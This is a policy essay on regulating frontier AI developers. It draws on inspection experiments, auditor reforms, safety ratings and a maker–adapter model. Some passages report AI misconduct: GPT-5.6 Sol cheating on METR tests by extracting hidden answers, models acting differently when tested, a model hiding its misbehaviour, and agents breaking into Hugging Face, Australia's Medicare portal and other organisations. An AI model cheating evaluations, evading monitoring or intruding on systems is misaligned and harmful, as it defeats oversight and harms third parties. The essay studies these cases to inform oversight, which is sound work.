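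Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends that regulators in this position work out how large the benefits must be to justify the rule. Even a cautious lower estimate of the benefits may turn out to be large enough. In the example, a regulator choosing between uniform and targeted rules needs to know only whether B is above or below about $42 million a year. If a disaster would cost $10 billion, the rule would have to reduce a careless company's yearly chance of causing one by about 0.4 percentage points. If it would cost $1 trillion, a reduction of 1 in 24,000 would be enough.

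Such small probabilities are very hard to estimate. B counts only the harm that the rule prevents, so even the risk of a terrible disaster does not justify every rule. If a careless company had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and the rule removed only a tenth of that risk, B would be $10 million. With the example's other figures unchanged, the regulator would do better to have no rule and look for one that worked.

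The answer also depends on which effects the regulator counts. In the malaria study, a doctor who considered only deaths would treat an adult without a test if the chance of malaria was above 7.1%. Including the cost of treatment raised the threshold to 52.5%, even at the higher of the two values the study used for preventing a death. Similarly, an AI regulator that counted only lives would restrict developers much more readily than one that also counted the medicines that might arrive late.

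#### Who gains and who pays

The calculation treats a dollar as equally important whoever loses it. If B is $45 million, binding all ten developers is worth $40 million and targeting is worth $38 million, so the uniform rule is only slightly better, but the two rules distribute losses very differently. Compared with the uniform rule, targeting would save the careful developers $32 million and the careless ones it missed $3 million. It would also cost $10 million in testing and expose outsiders to another $27 million of expected harm. A regulator that thought outsiders had the stronger claim would prefer the uniform rule by much more than $2 million. One that thought careful developers should not pay for other companies' carelessness might choose to target, although it would still wrongly flag one or two careful developers.

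## How well inspectors pick out the worst offenders

Regulators' judgment of firms is easier to measure in older industries than in AI, because thousands of firms pollute or injure people every year and researchers can check what inspectors missed. Two large studies used randomly assigned inspections to estimate how much targeting helps.

The first experiment took place in Gujarat, an Indian state whose pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 plants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the rate of inspection at some plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator normally chose which plants to visit, but it had to assign the extra visits at random. Half of the 960 plants in the experiment got the extra visits, and the officials who decided on penalties did not know which ones (*Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”*, 2018).

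Doubling the number of inspections made little difference. The share of pollution readings within the legal limit rose by 3.7 percentage points, from about 61%, but the increase could have been due to chance. A letter reminding plants of their legal limits had no significant effect either.

Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants, since random visits found fewer extreme violators than visits the regulator chose. To test this, they built a model in which each plant compares the cost of running its pollution controls with the penalties it expects, which depend on how often inspectors come. They found that the regulator concentrated its own visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. In simulations, the visits the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same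 number of random visits.

The regulator managed this with very poor information. Much of the variation in pollution is unrelated to a plant's region or other recorded features, and the model's estimates imply that the regulator could see only about 2% of that variation. But officials knew something beyond their own measurements. At the end of the experiment, the researchers measured each plant's pollution and kept the results from the regulator. Over the next year, among plants that had not had extra inspections, those at more than five times the limit received about 0.67 more visits than similar plants within it, compared with an average of 1.4 visits. Controlling for the regulator's own recent readings did not weaken the overall link between hidden pollution and visits, so inspectors were presumably noticing other signs, such as smoke or complaints.

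Poor information is a reason to concentrate inspections more. In the simulations, a regulator that knew little did best by focusing heavily on the few plants that looked dirtiest. A better-informed regulator could trust milder warning signs, so it spread its inspections more widely and reached more plants that were cheap to clean up.

The threefold advantage comes from the model, not from a direct comparison of two groups of plants, so it depends on the model being roughly right. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an earlier report on the same experiment, suggested another reason the extra visits had little effect, which is that penalties came several steps after an inspection, if at all. The regulator's records support this. When officials could have acted against a plant, they left it alone about 83% of the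 time, and about 70% of the time even when its last reading was more than five times the limit. One plant went through an inspection in September 2008, two orders to close and several rounds of repairs before the regulator was satisfied in June 2009.

The two explanations are fairly compatible. If officials rarely punish anyone but the worst violators, random visits achieve little, because inspectors who visit at random mostly find ordinary violators or none.

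### Injuries at American workplaces

The second study used a lottery the regulator was already running. Each year from 1999 to 2014, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) drew up a list of about 3,500 workplaces with especially high injury rates and a second list of about 7,000 with the next highest. Many local offices could not visit every workplace on a list, so software chose some at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared the workplaces it chose with those it passed over. Their sample, described in an appendix by Johnson and colleagues, had 16,141 entries from the lists for 2001 to 2010, and the software had assigned 6,977 of them to inspection.

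On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work over the next five years, a 9% drop. Johnson and colleagues estimate that each such injury costs society about $53,500, so each inspection avoided roughly $128,000 in injury costs. But OSHA had already identified every workplace in the sample as dangerous. Workplaces on the first list reported 12.8 injuries a year per 100 workers, compared with an average of 2.3 for private employers, so inspecting an ordinary workplace would probably prevent far fewer injuries.

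OSHA could have chosen better from its lists of workplaces. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries, based on facts such as a workplace's size, industry, age and past injuries. They found that inspecting those workplaces could have prevented up to twice as many injuries, a benefit worth up to $850 million over the decade. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. This is encouraging for regulators because it is usually easier to predict who will do harm than who will respond to an inspection.

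Some of the gain probably comes from counting injuries instead of comparing rates. Suppose a warehouse with 50 workers has 12 injuries a year per 100 workers, and a factory with 1,000 workers has 8. OSHA would rank the warehouse as more dangerous, but the warehouse has 6 injuries a year and the factory has 80. If an inspection prevents 9% of them, visiting the factory prevents about 7 injuries a year, while visiting the warehouse prevents about one every two years.

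Better prediction does not help much against employers who hide injuries. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* criticizes OSHA for planning its proactive inspections using only the injury rates that employers reported. This sent inspectors to many employers that had high injury rates but obeyed every rule, and missed violators whose rates looked low because their records were inaccurate. The new models use more information, but much of it comes from the same reports.

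Reliance on employers' injury reports also limits the study. An inspection might lead an employer to keep fuller records, which would make inspections look less effective, or to conceal injuries, which would make them look more effective. Johnson and colleagues therefore focused on serious injuries, which employers report more reliably, and note that OSHA's audits found little misreporting. Later injury data were missing for 15% of the sample, but no more often for inspected workplaces than for others. A permanent change in targeting might work less well than they estimate, since employers could learn what attracts inspectors and adjust their records.

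### Choosing whom to inspect is not choosing whom to exempt

Both studies are good evidence for targeted enforcement, but neither tested a targeted rule, which would exempt firms that looked safe. Every plant in Gujarat had to stay within the pollution limits however rarely inspectors came, and OSHA's safety standards applied even to workplaces that never appeared on its lists.

A regulator's judgement about which plants are serious violators can be good enough for choosing inspections but far too poor for granting exemptions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants are serious violators and the regulator can inspect 100 plants. Random inspections would find about 10 violators. If the regulator picks them out three times as well as random selection, it finds 30. The other 70 are among the 900 plants it did not inspect, so exempting those 900 because they looked clean would release most of the violators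 from the rule.

The 70 violators also behave differently under the two policies. Unlike an exempt plant, a plant that is bound by the rules but rarely inspected still faces some chance of a visit, and in the model of Duflo and colleagues, plants run their equipment only because of that chance. A regulator can also correct a poor choice of inspections the next year, but it may have no power to enter a plant it has exempted and discover that the exemption was a mistake.

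Targeted inspection therefore complements a uniform rule. It lowers the cost of enforcing the rule and spares careful firms many visits without relying on anyone's judgement that they are careful. A regulator that targets its visits should still make some at random, because visiting only suspects won't show it how many offenders it is missing. The researchers in Gujarat could tell how good the regulator's choices were only because they had random visits and their own measurements for comparison.

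### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Many regulators rely on private auditors instead of their own inspectors, and the audited firms usually choose and pay the auditors. Gujarat required certain plants to have environmental audits of this kind. Regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the results were unreliable. An audit often cost less than the pollution readings alone would have, which suggests that many auditors did not take the readings.

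During the inspection experiment, the researchers also changed the auditing rules for 233 of 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements after a random 20% of visits. In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors.

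Auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit under the old rules, when the true level was typically higher. They reported much more truthfully under the new rules, and the plants then polluted less. Inaccurate reports fell by nearly 80% and pollution by 28%, according to EPIC, a University of Chicago research institute that has promoted the reform. Gujarat adopted the new system in January 2015.

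Honest audits seem to have achieved more than extra inspections, but the advantage is less clear in the share of readings that met the legal limit. That share rose by about 3 percentage points under the new audits, which could have been chance. The clearest change was that readings above ten times the limit became rarer, so much of the improvement may have come from the worst plants. The reform introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements all at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

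California's new law and the FRONTIER Act would both leave developers to pay their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. California bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. The Gujarat results do not prove that AI evaluators would lie. Evaluators with a public reputation have more to lose than an obscure laboratory selling cheap pollution reports, and their clients may want to know what is wrong with their models. But the two careless developers would have the strongest reason to look for a lenient auditor, just as they would for a lax certifier.

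Developers could fairly easily fund evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Each of the ten developers could pay $5 million a year into a common fund, and the regulator could use it to pay evaluators that the regulator chose. Developers could not then replace an evaluator whose findings they disliked. The regulator would need several competent evaluators to choose from and would have to let developers object to one with a real conflict of interest.

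Repeat checks would need to be more frequent for AI audits than they were in Gujarat. An auditor who falsified 20 visits there, each with a one-in-five chance of a check, would have had about a 1% chance of escaping every check. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that falsified its one audit a year would have an 80% chance of escaping. With only ten developers, the regulator could have a second team repeat part of every audit. AI audits are also easier to repeat than emissions tests, because a developer can save an exact copy of the model for the second team to test, whereas a plant's emissions may have changed by the time anyone comes back.

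A bonus for accuracy would be harder to copy in AI evaluations. Someone else can repeat a pollution measurement, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If the regulator paid them for agreeing with each other, both might learn to give the safest-sounding answer. It could instead pay for specific faults that a second team could reproduce, but this would reward evaluators for finding problems and not for correctly reporting that there were none.

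### From thousands of plants to ten developers

The regulators in Gujarat and the United States had to target their visits because they had far more firms than inspectors. A regulator overseeing ten frontier developers can visit them all. It still has to divide its experts' time, and should probably give more of it to a company that gives cause for concern, but it does not need to leave half the industry with fewer than one inspection a year.

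Leaving any AI developer uninspected would also be more dangerous than leaving out a factory. The regulator in Gujarat was trying to reduce total pollution, so it could afford to neglect a dirty plant that looked clean if it caught enough others. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, catching another would not make up for missing it. In that case, a poorly informed regulator should inspect every developer to a thorough minimum standard and concentrate only the additional inspections on its main suspects. It also could not rely on the slow correction that eventually worked at the Gujarat plant, where nine months of orders and repairs followed the first inspection.

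AI regulators also cannot use past incidents to identify likely offenders as OSHA could. The 9% fall in the study amounted to 2.4 injuries, so a typical workplace would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in five years. With data from thousands of such workplaces, OSHA could use machine learning to find which features predict harm. Frontier developers have far fewer serious incidents, and none has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that regulators most want to prevent.

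Even an experiment on AI inspections would take far too long if it had to count serious incidents. The ten developers in the earlier example had 0.8 serious incidents a year between them. Suppose a regulator chose five of them at random to inspect and left the other five alone, and inspections reduced incidents by 9%, as at OSHA. The regulator would need more than 4,000 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could instead measure smaller and more frequent things, such as how quickly a company fixes reported faults, but it would then be assuming that these are related to catastrophes.

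The finding about penalties applies more easily to AI. Extra inspections did little in Gujarat, where officials usually took no action even against heavy polluters. Inspecting every AI company would probably do little too if nobody had the power or the will to act on the reports, and careful developers would still bear the cost of being inspected.

Both studies also measured officials who were mostly trying to find the most harmful firms. An AI regulator with the same freedom to choose whom to inspect might use it to harass a company that had offended the government. Some suspected this motive behind the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The regulator could guard against such abuse by publishing a minimum number of inspections for every developer and giving a written reason for each extra one.

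## How well anyone can tell safe AI developers from risky ones

The researchers in Gujarat could check the regulator's judgement against their own pollution readings, but nobody has a comparable measure of how careful an AI developer is. A regulator has to infer it from companies' promises, outside ratings, model tests and records of past incidents.

### Promises and published frameworks

Companies' own statements are the easiest evidence to collect. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The promises included testing models for serious dangers, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme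 for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence of each indicator in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%.

Much of this wide spread probably reflects the difference between companies that build frontier models and companies that mostly don't. Wang and colleagues note that a promise to secure model weights makes little sense for a company that largely doesn't develop models. A regulator of ten frontier developers needs to know which of them are careless, and the gaps between the leading companies are much smaller.

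The scoring also penalizes companies for not publishing. A zero means that the search found too little published evidence, although most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. On the security of model weights, the average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security but withhold details that could help thieves, so the score is least informative about weight security, one of the most important precautions.

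A company can also withdraw a promise after gaining credit for it. Anthropic retreated from its pledge to pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If a company can rewrite its safety framework at any time, the framework mainly shows which precautions the company is currently willing to take.

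Officials can learn more from a missing safety framework than from a published one, at least while publication is voluntary. Once the law requires large developers to publish frameworks, as California's does, a careless company will publish one too. Officials could then learn only from the framework's content or from whether the company follows it.

### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on more evidence. The Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected material on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators that ranged from benchmark results to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. In the scores below, an A is worth 4.

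| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the Institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering is also one of the indicators, and the answers give the experts evidence on several others. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition and ranked fourth. This time it did not answer and fell to seventh, which could be because its practices got worse, the experts had less evidence, or both.

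The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice, that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, and that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights. Mistral, which releases open models that anyone can download and modify, objected that the institute's framework does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection may be fair for some indicators, but not for the one on whether users can remove a model's safeguards, because open models are more dangerous than closed ones in that respect.

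Other raters test how models behave instead of grading their developers. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models act as autonomous agents, with open models doing worst. Such tests depend less on what companies disclose, but they can't measure how well a company controls the models it doesn't release.

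A regulator could reasonably use these ratings to find companies with hardly any visible safety programme. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, for example, and recommended that four of the other companies each publish a full safety framework. The ratings are much weaker evidence about the leaders. OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by about a quarter of a grade point, and the grades are averages of a few people's judgements. No one can say how often careless companies receive good ratings, because there is no independent list of careful companies to check the ratings against.

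### Testing the models

Testing a model directly avoids relying on its developer's account of it, but the results can be very hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to METR (2026), the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

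METR got three very different results, depending on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The lowest figure is about the same as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. If a law imposed stricter duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the first method and covered under the other two. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

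METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

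Models also often detect that they are being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Test results can therefore make a model look either safer or riskier than it is.

Governments have not publicly settled which results should count as dangerous. *AISN #79* reported that the White House has a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to release it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Developers therefore cannot tell in advance what officials would object to.

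Even an accurate test would mostly measure how dangerous a model is, not how careful its developer is. A careful company might build a model that is extremely good at hacking and guard it well. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI testing company Apollo Research, argues that many risks depend as much on a developer's procedures and controls as on the model itself. It also argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits from this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but testing a finished model does come too late to stop an earlier version from doing harm.

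### The incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 offer a rough check on the ratings, because most became public after the Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3. If a reputation for care were a good guide to risk, the companies with the best grades should have had few incidents.

On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #78*. OpenAI had the highest score for keeping its voluntary commitments and led the Institute's ranking for risk assessment.

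Anthropic, which ranked first overall, also had incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Outsiders therefore learned of the earliest tests at least three months later. The evidence about Google, which ranked third, is thinner. A brief mention in bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* describes Google's Gemini model getting into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May.

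A high grade evidently did not guarantee that a company could contain its agents. This record doesn't show that the lower-ranked companies were safer either, since they may have run fewer agents, used less capable models or failed to notice what their agents did. Employees might reveal some of what companies miss or hide, but more easily at some companies than at others. The Institute found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A year without reported incidents at such a company would be weak evidence that it was safe.

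#### The Medicare breach

The Medicare breach shows what takes up the time between an incident and its disclosure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told the Australian government on September 10.

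That is 83 days after the breach. OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and it took at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency that runs the portal first saw the email a day and a half later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

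A legal reporting deadline could have shortened the wait after August 12, but not the time before it. If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that never reviews its records never has to report anything. The agency was also slow, so faster reporting would help only if someone in government were ready to read the reports.

### Whether candid companies look worse

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went looking for misbehaviour by its own models. A less careful company might not have looked, and so might now have a cleaner record. The incident record may therefore be biased against candid companies, although the ratings may favour them.

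This effect could be strong enough to make reporting an incident evidence that a developer is careful. In the earlier example, each careless developer has a 20% chance of a serious incident each year and each careful one has a 5% chance. If careful developers find and report 90% of their incidents and careless ones only 10%, the eight careful developers would together report an average of 0.36 incidents a year, and the two careless ones 0.04. Only one in ten reported incidents would then come from a careless developer, although two in ten developers are careless.

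A careless company in the example has four times as many incidents as a careful one, so it will look worse only if its reporting rate is more than a quarter of the careful company's. With careful companies reporting 90% of their incidents, careless ones would have to report more than 22.5% of theirs. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures.

OpenAI shared incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved and hid what it had done. METR found this reassuring, because a company that catches these incidents would probably catch worse ones. METR added that it might worry more if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

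Candour is evidence of good character, but a company that honestly reports every escape and cannot prevent the next one is still risky. If every incident counted in a company's favour, nobody could tell from its record that it was careless.

Incidents that victims discover are fairer evidence of how often a company's agents escape than incidents only the developer could have found. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, so the public would have heard about it however secretive OpenAI was. The number of incidents a developer finds depends on both how well it contains its agents and how hard it looks. Incidents found by victims still have to be compared with how many agents the company runs, and too few are known to rank ten companies, but regulators should at least count the two kinds separately.

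### A common duty to report and admit evaluators

Each source of evidence is limited because companies decide how much of it exists. A uniform rule could fix this by requiring every frontier developer to report incidents and allow outside evaluations. The rule would prevent little harm directly, but it would give officials much better evidence for deciding which companies need stricter rules.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can challenge the redactions publicly. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*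 (2026), the aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does.

OpenAI ran a smaller pilot from July 21 to August 11, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

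These reviews seem to have revealed more about the companies' defences than any rating did. METR's earlier three-week exercise at Anthropic also found new vulnerabilities, but the two exercises can't show which company is more careful, because they covered different systems and used different numbers of researchers. A regulator could compare companies only if evaluators did similar work with similar access at each one. Companies can also refuse access, and four of the nine in the Index would not even answer a survey.

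The law would therefore need to require access and set its terms. Regulators should see the full findings even if the public sees a redacted version, and they should choose the evaluators, given what happened when plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors. Incident reports should state how many agent runs a company carried out and how many it checked. Without those figures, a company that reviews all of its billion runs will look worse than one that carries out a million and reviews none.

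#### Checking whether companies look for incidents

A duty to report only known incidents would reward companies for not looking for them. Evaluators could counter this by staging harmless break-ins among a company's internal agent runs and counting how many its monitoring catches. Suppose one company catches 45 of 50 staged break-ins and reports nine real incidents in the same period. It probably had about ten. A second company that catches only five of 50 and reports two real incidents probably had about twenty.

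The estimate depends on how realistic the staged incidents are, since real ones may be subtler, and such small numbers leave a lot to chance. But officials could use it to judge whether a company with few reported incidents is safe or just inattentive, which they cannot do from the present record.

Companies also need a reason not to hide what they find. If reporting an incident leads to stricter rules that cost the company $5 million, and officials discover half of all hidden incidents, the penalty for hiding one has to exceed $10 million. Evaluators with access to internal records would raise the chance of discovery, so a smaller penalty would be enough. Officials could also lower the cost of reporting by acting on repeated failures to fix a problem instead of on the first report.

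#### When the record is good enough to target

Serious incidents are too rare for a regulator to use them to sort ten companies quickly, but evaluators find smaller faults far more often. Suppose evaluators report eight faults to each developer in a year. A careful developer has a 90% chance of fixing each fault on time, and a careless one has a 50% chance. If the regulator classes any developer that fixes five or fewer on time as risky, it will catch about 86% of the careless developers and wrongly flag about 4% of the careful ones.

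Those figures would make targeting much more attractive. In the earlier example of a security law, the uniform rule became the better choice once it prevented about $42 million of harm a year at each careless developer. With the better record, and with the reporting duty already covering the cost of testing, that threshold would rise to about $138 million.

The security law would still have to treat all ten developers alike in the first year, before the record existed. If the law prevented $100 million of harm at each careless developer, waiting for the record would forgo the $150 million gain calculated earlier. The regulator should therefore start with the uniform rule and relax it for developers with good records.

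The example optimistically assumes that a company that quickly fixes reported problems is careful in general. Once companies know that officials are counting repairs, a careless one could fix whatever evaluators report and neglect everything else. Evaluators would have to keep changing what they look for, so companies would have to keep admitting them even after officials had sorted the careful companies from the risky ones.

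## When uniform rules make things worse

A safety rule can waste money or, worse, make AI systems more dangerous than having no rule would, or drive out companies that would have been careful. In Han and colleagues' race model, for example, strict rules do harm when the risk of disaster is low.

A uniform rule's failure supports targeting only if exempting the careful developers would have prevented it. Suppose a law requires all ten developers to run a test that detects nothing. Requiring only the two careless developers to run it would save money but make nobody safer, because the test doesn't work. Other rules fail because they require too little, or because they don't cover a company whose conduct matters. In that last case, the remedy is to cover more companies.

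### Weak rules for companies that adapt models

Many people use frontier models through products that other companies build on them. A software firm might adapt one to summarise patients' records. Laufer and colleagues show that weak regulation can backfire in a model with two companies, a maker that builds a general-purpose AI model and an adapter that turns it into a product.

The regulator first announces a safety floor for the maker, the adapter or both. The maker then decides how safe and how capable to make its model. The adapter sees the result, adds whatever safety and performance it wants, and sells the product. The two companies share the revenue. If either pulls out, both earn nothing.

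In the main example, each unit of safety in the finished product earns 1 in revenue, which the maker and the adapter split equally. Adding x units of safety costs a company x², and performance works the same way. Each company keeps 0.5 for every unit it adds, so it stops at 0.25, where the cost of adding a little more (2x per unit) reaches 0.5. With no rule, the maker brings safety to 0.25 and the adapter raises it from there to 0.5.

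Now suppose the law requires the adapter, but not the maker, to reach 0.4, which is below the finished product's current safety level of 0.5. If the maker does nothing about safety, the adapter now has to reach 0.4 by itself before it can sell. The maker used to earn 0.25 from safety and spend 0.0625 on it, leaving 0.1875. It now does better by spending nothing and earning half of 0.4, or 0.2. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the finished product's safety falls to 0.4.

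If a floor of θ applies only to the adapter, the maker gains by doing nothing when θ/2 is more than 0.1875, which means θ is above 0.375. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 make the product less safe, lower floors change nothing, and higher ones make it safer. Without a rule, the maker would not gain by doing nothing, because the adapter would add only 0.25 whatever the maker did.

The table compares several pairs of floors in this example. Profits include what each company earns from performance.

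| Floor on maker | Floor on adapter | Safety of finished product | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A strict floor on the adapter alone improves safety, but the adapter pays for nearly all of the improvement. With a floor above 0.75, the adapter would lose money unless the maker contributed more. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly object that regulating uses can burden model development too, because customers who face high compliance costs adopt fewer models.

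Safety floors on both companies can leave both better off. Each unit of safety is worth 1 to the two companies together, so they would jointly do best if each added 0.5. Neither will do so voluntarily, because each pays the whole cost of its own effort but receives only half the revenue. A mutual promise to do more would not be credible, because the maker knows that the adapter moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. A law that binds both companies makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues find that floors of 0.5 and 1 give the highest combined profit in the example.

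The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this general form, some weak floor on the adapter alone will backfire whenever, without a rule, both companies would have invested in both safety and performance. In simulations, letting the companies renegotiate how they share the revenue did not prevent the backfire. A floor on the maker alone never backfires.

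Binding both companies is not enough if the maker's floor is too low. With floors of 0.1 on the maker and 0.45 on the adapter, the maker would cut its effort to 0.1 and the product would end up at 0.45. A floor of 0.25 on the maker would prevent this, even though the maker already does that much without a rule. Requiring a company to do only what it already does can therefore be useful, because it stops the company from doing less once the law makes somebody else responsible.

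When the journal *PNAS* published the paper in July 2026, the news site Gizmodo covered it under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, which is much broader than the result. Yildirim (2026) explains in the article that the problem arises when rules concentrate on the companies that apply AI, and that the remedy is strict rules that also reach developers such as OpenAI and Google. In the example, a weak floor on the adapter is harmless if it is below 0.375.

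The evidence is also entirely theoretical. The proofs cover one maker and one adapter, and Laufer and colleagues leave competition to later work. An adapter that could switch to a safer model might deter a maker from cutting its spending. The proofs assume that an adapter can always add to the safety it receives, but adapting a model can weaken its safeguards. They also assume that customers pay for safety. If customers didn't, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so a weak floor would have no investment to reduce.

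Rules backfire in this way when they are weak and cover only some of the parties involved. This is an objection to laws that regulate only the uses of AI, like the Texas bill discussed earlier, but not to a rule that binds all ten frontier developers, because they make the AI.

### Compliance costs that drive companies out

Some compliance costs are the same for small and large companies, so a rule that barely affects a large company can drive a small one out of business. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, let researchers measure this. It applies to any firm that processes the personal data of people in the EU, regardless of the firm's size or location.

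*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and that new apps appeared at a 47% lower rate. In its survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

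Losing the apps that disappeared did little harm because they had few users, but the apps that were never released matter more, since developers cannot predict which apps will succeed. If they could, higher costs would deter only the apps that were going to fail. But NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a research summary, reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the fall in entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third. This estimate leaves out some of the value of privacy, and apps did become less intrusive after the law, although that partly continued an earlier trend.

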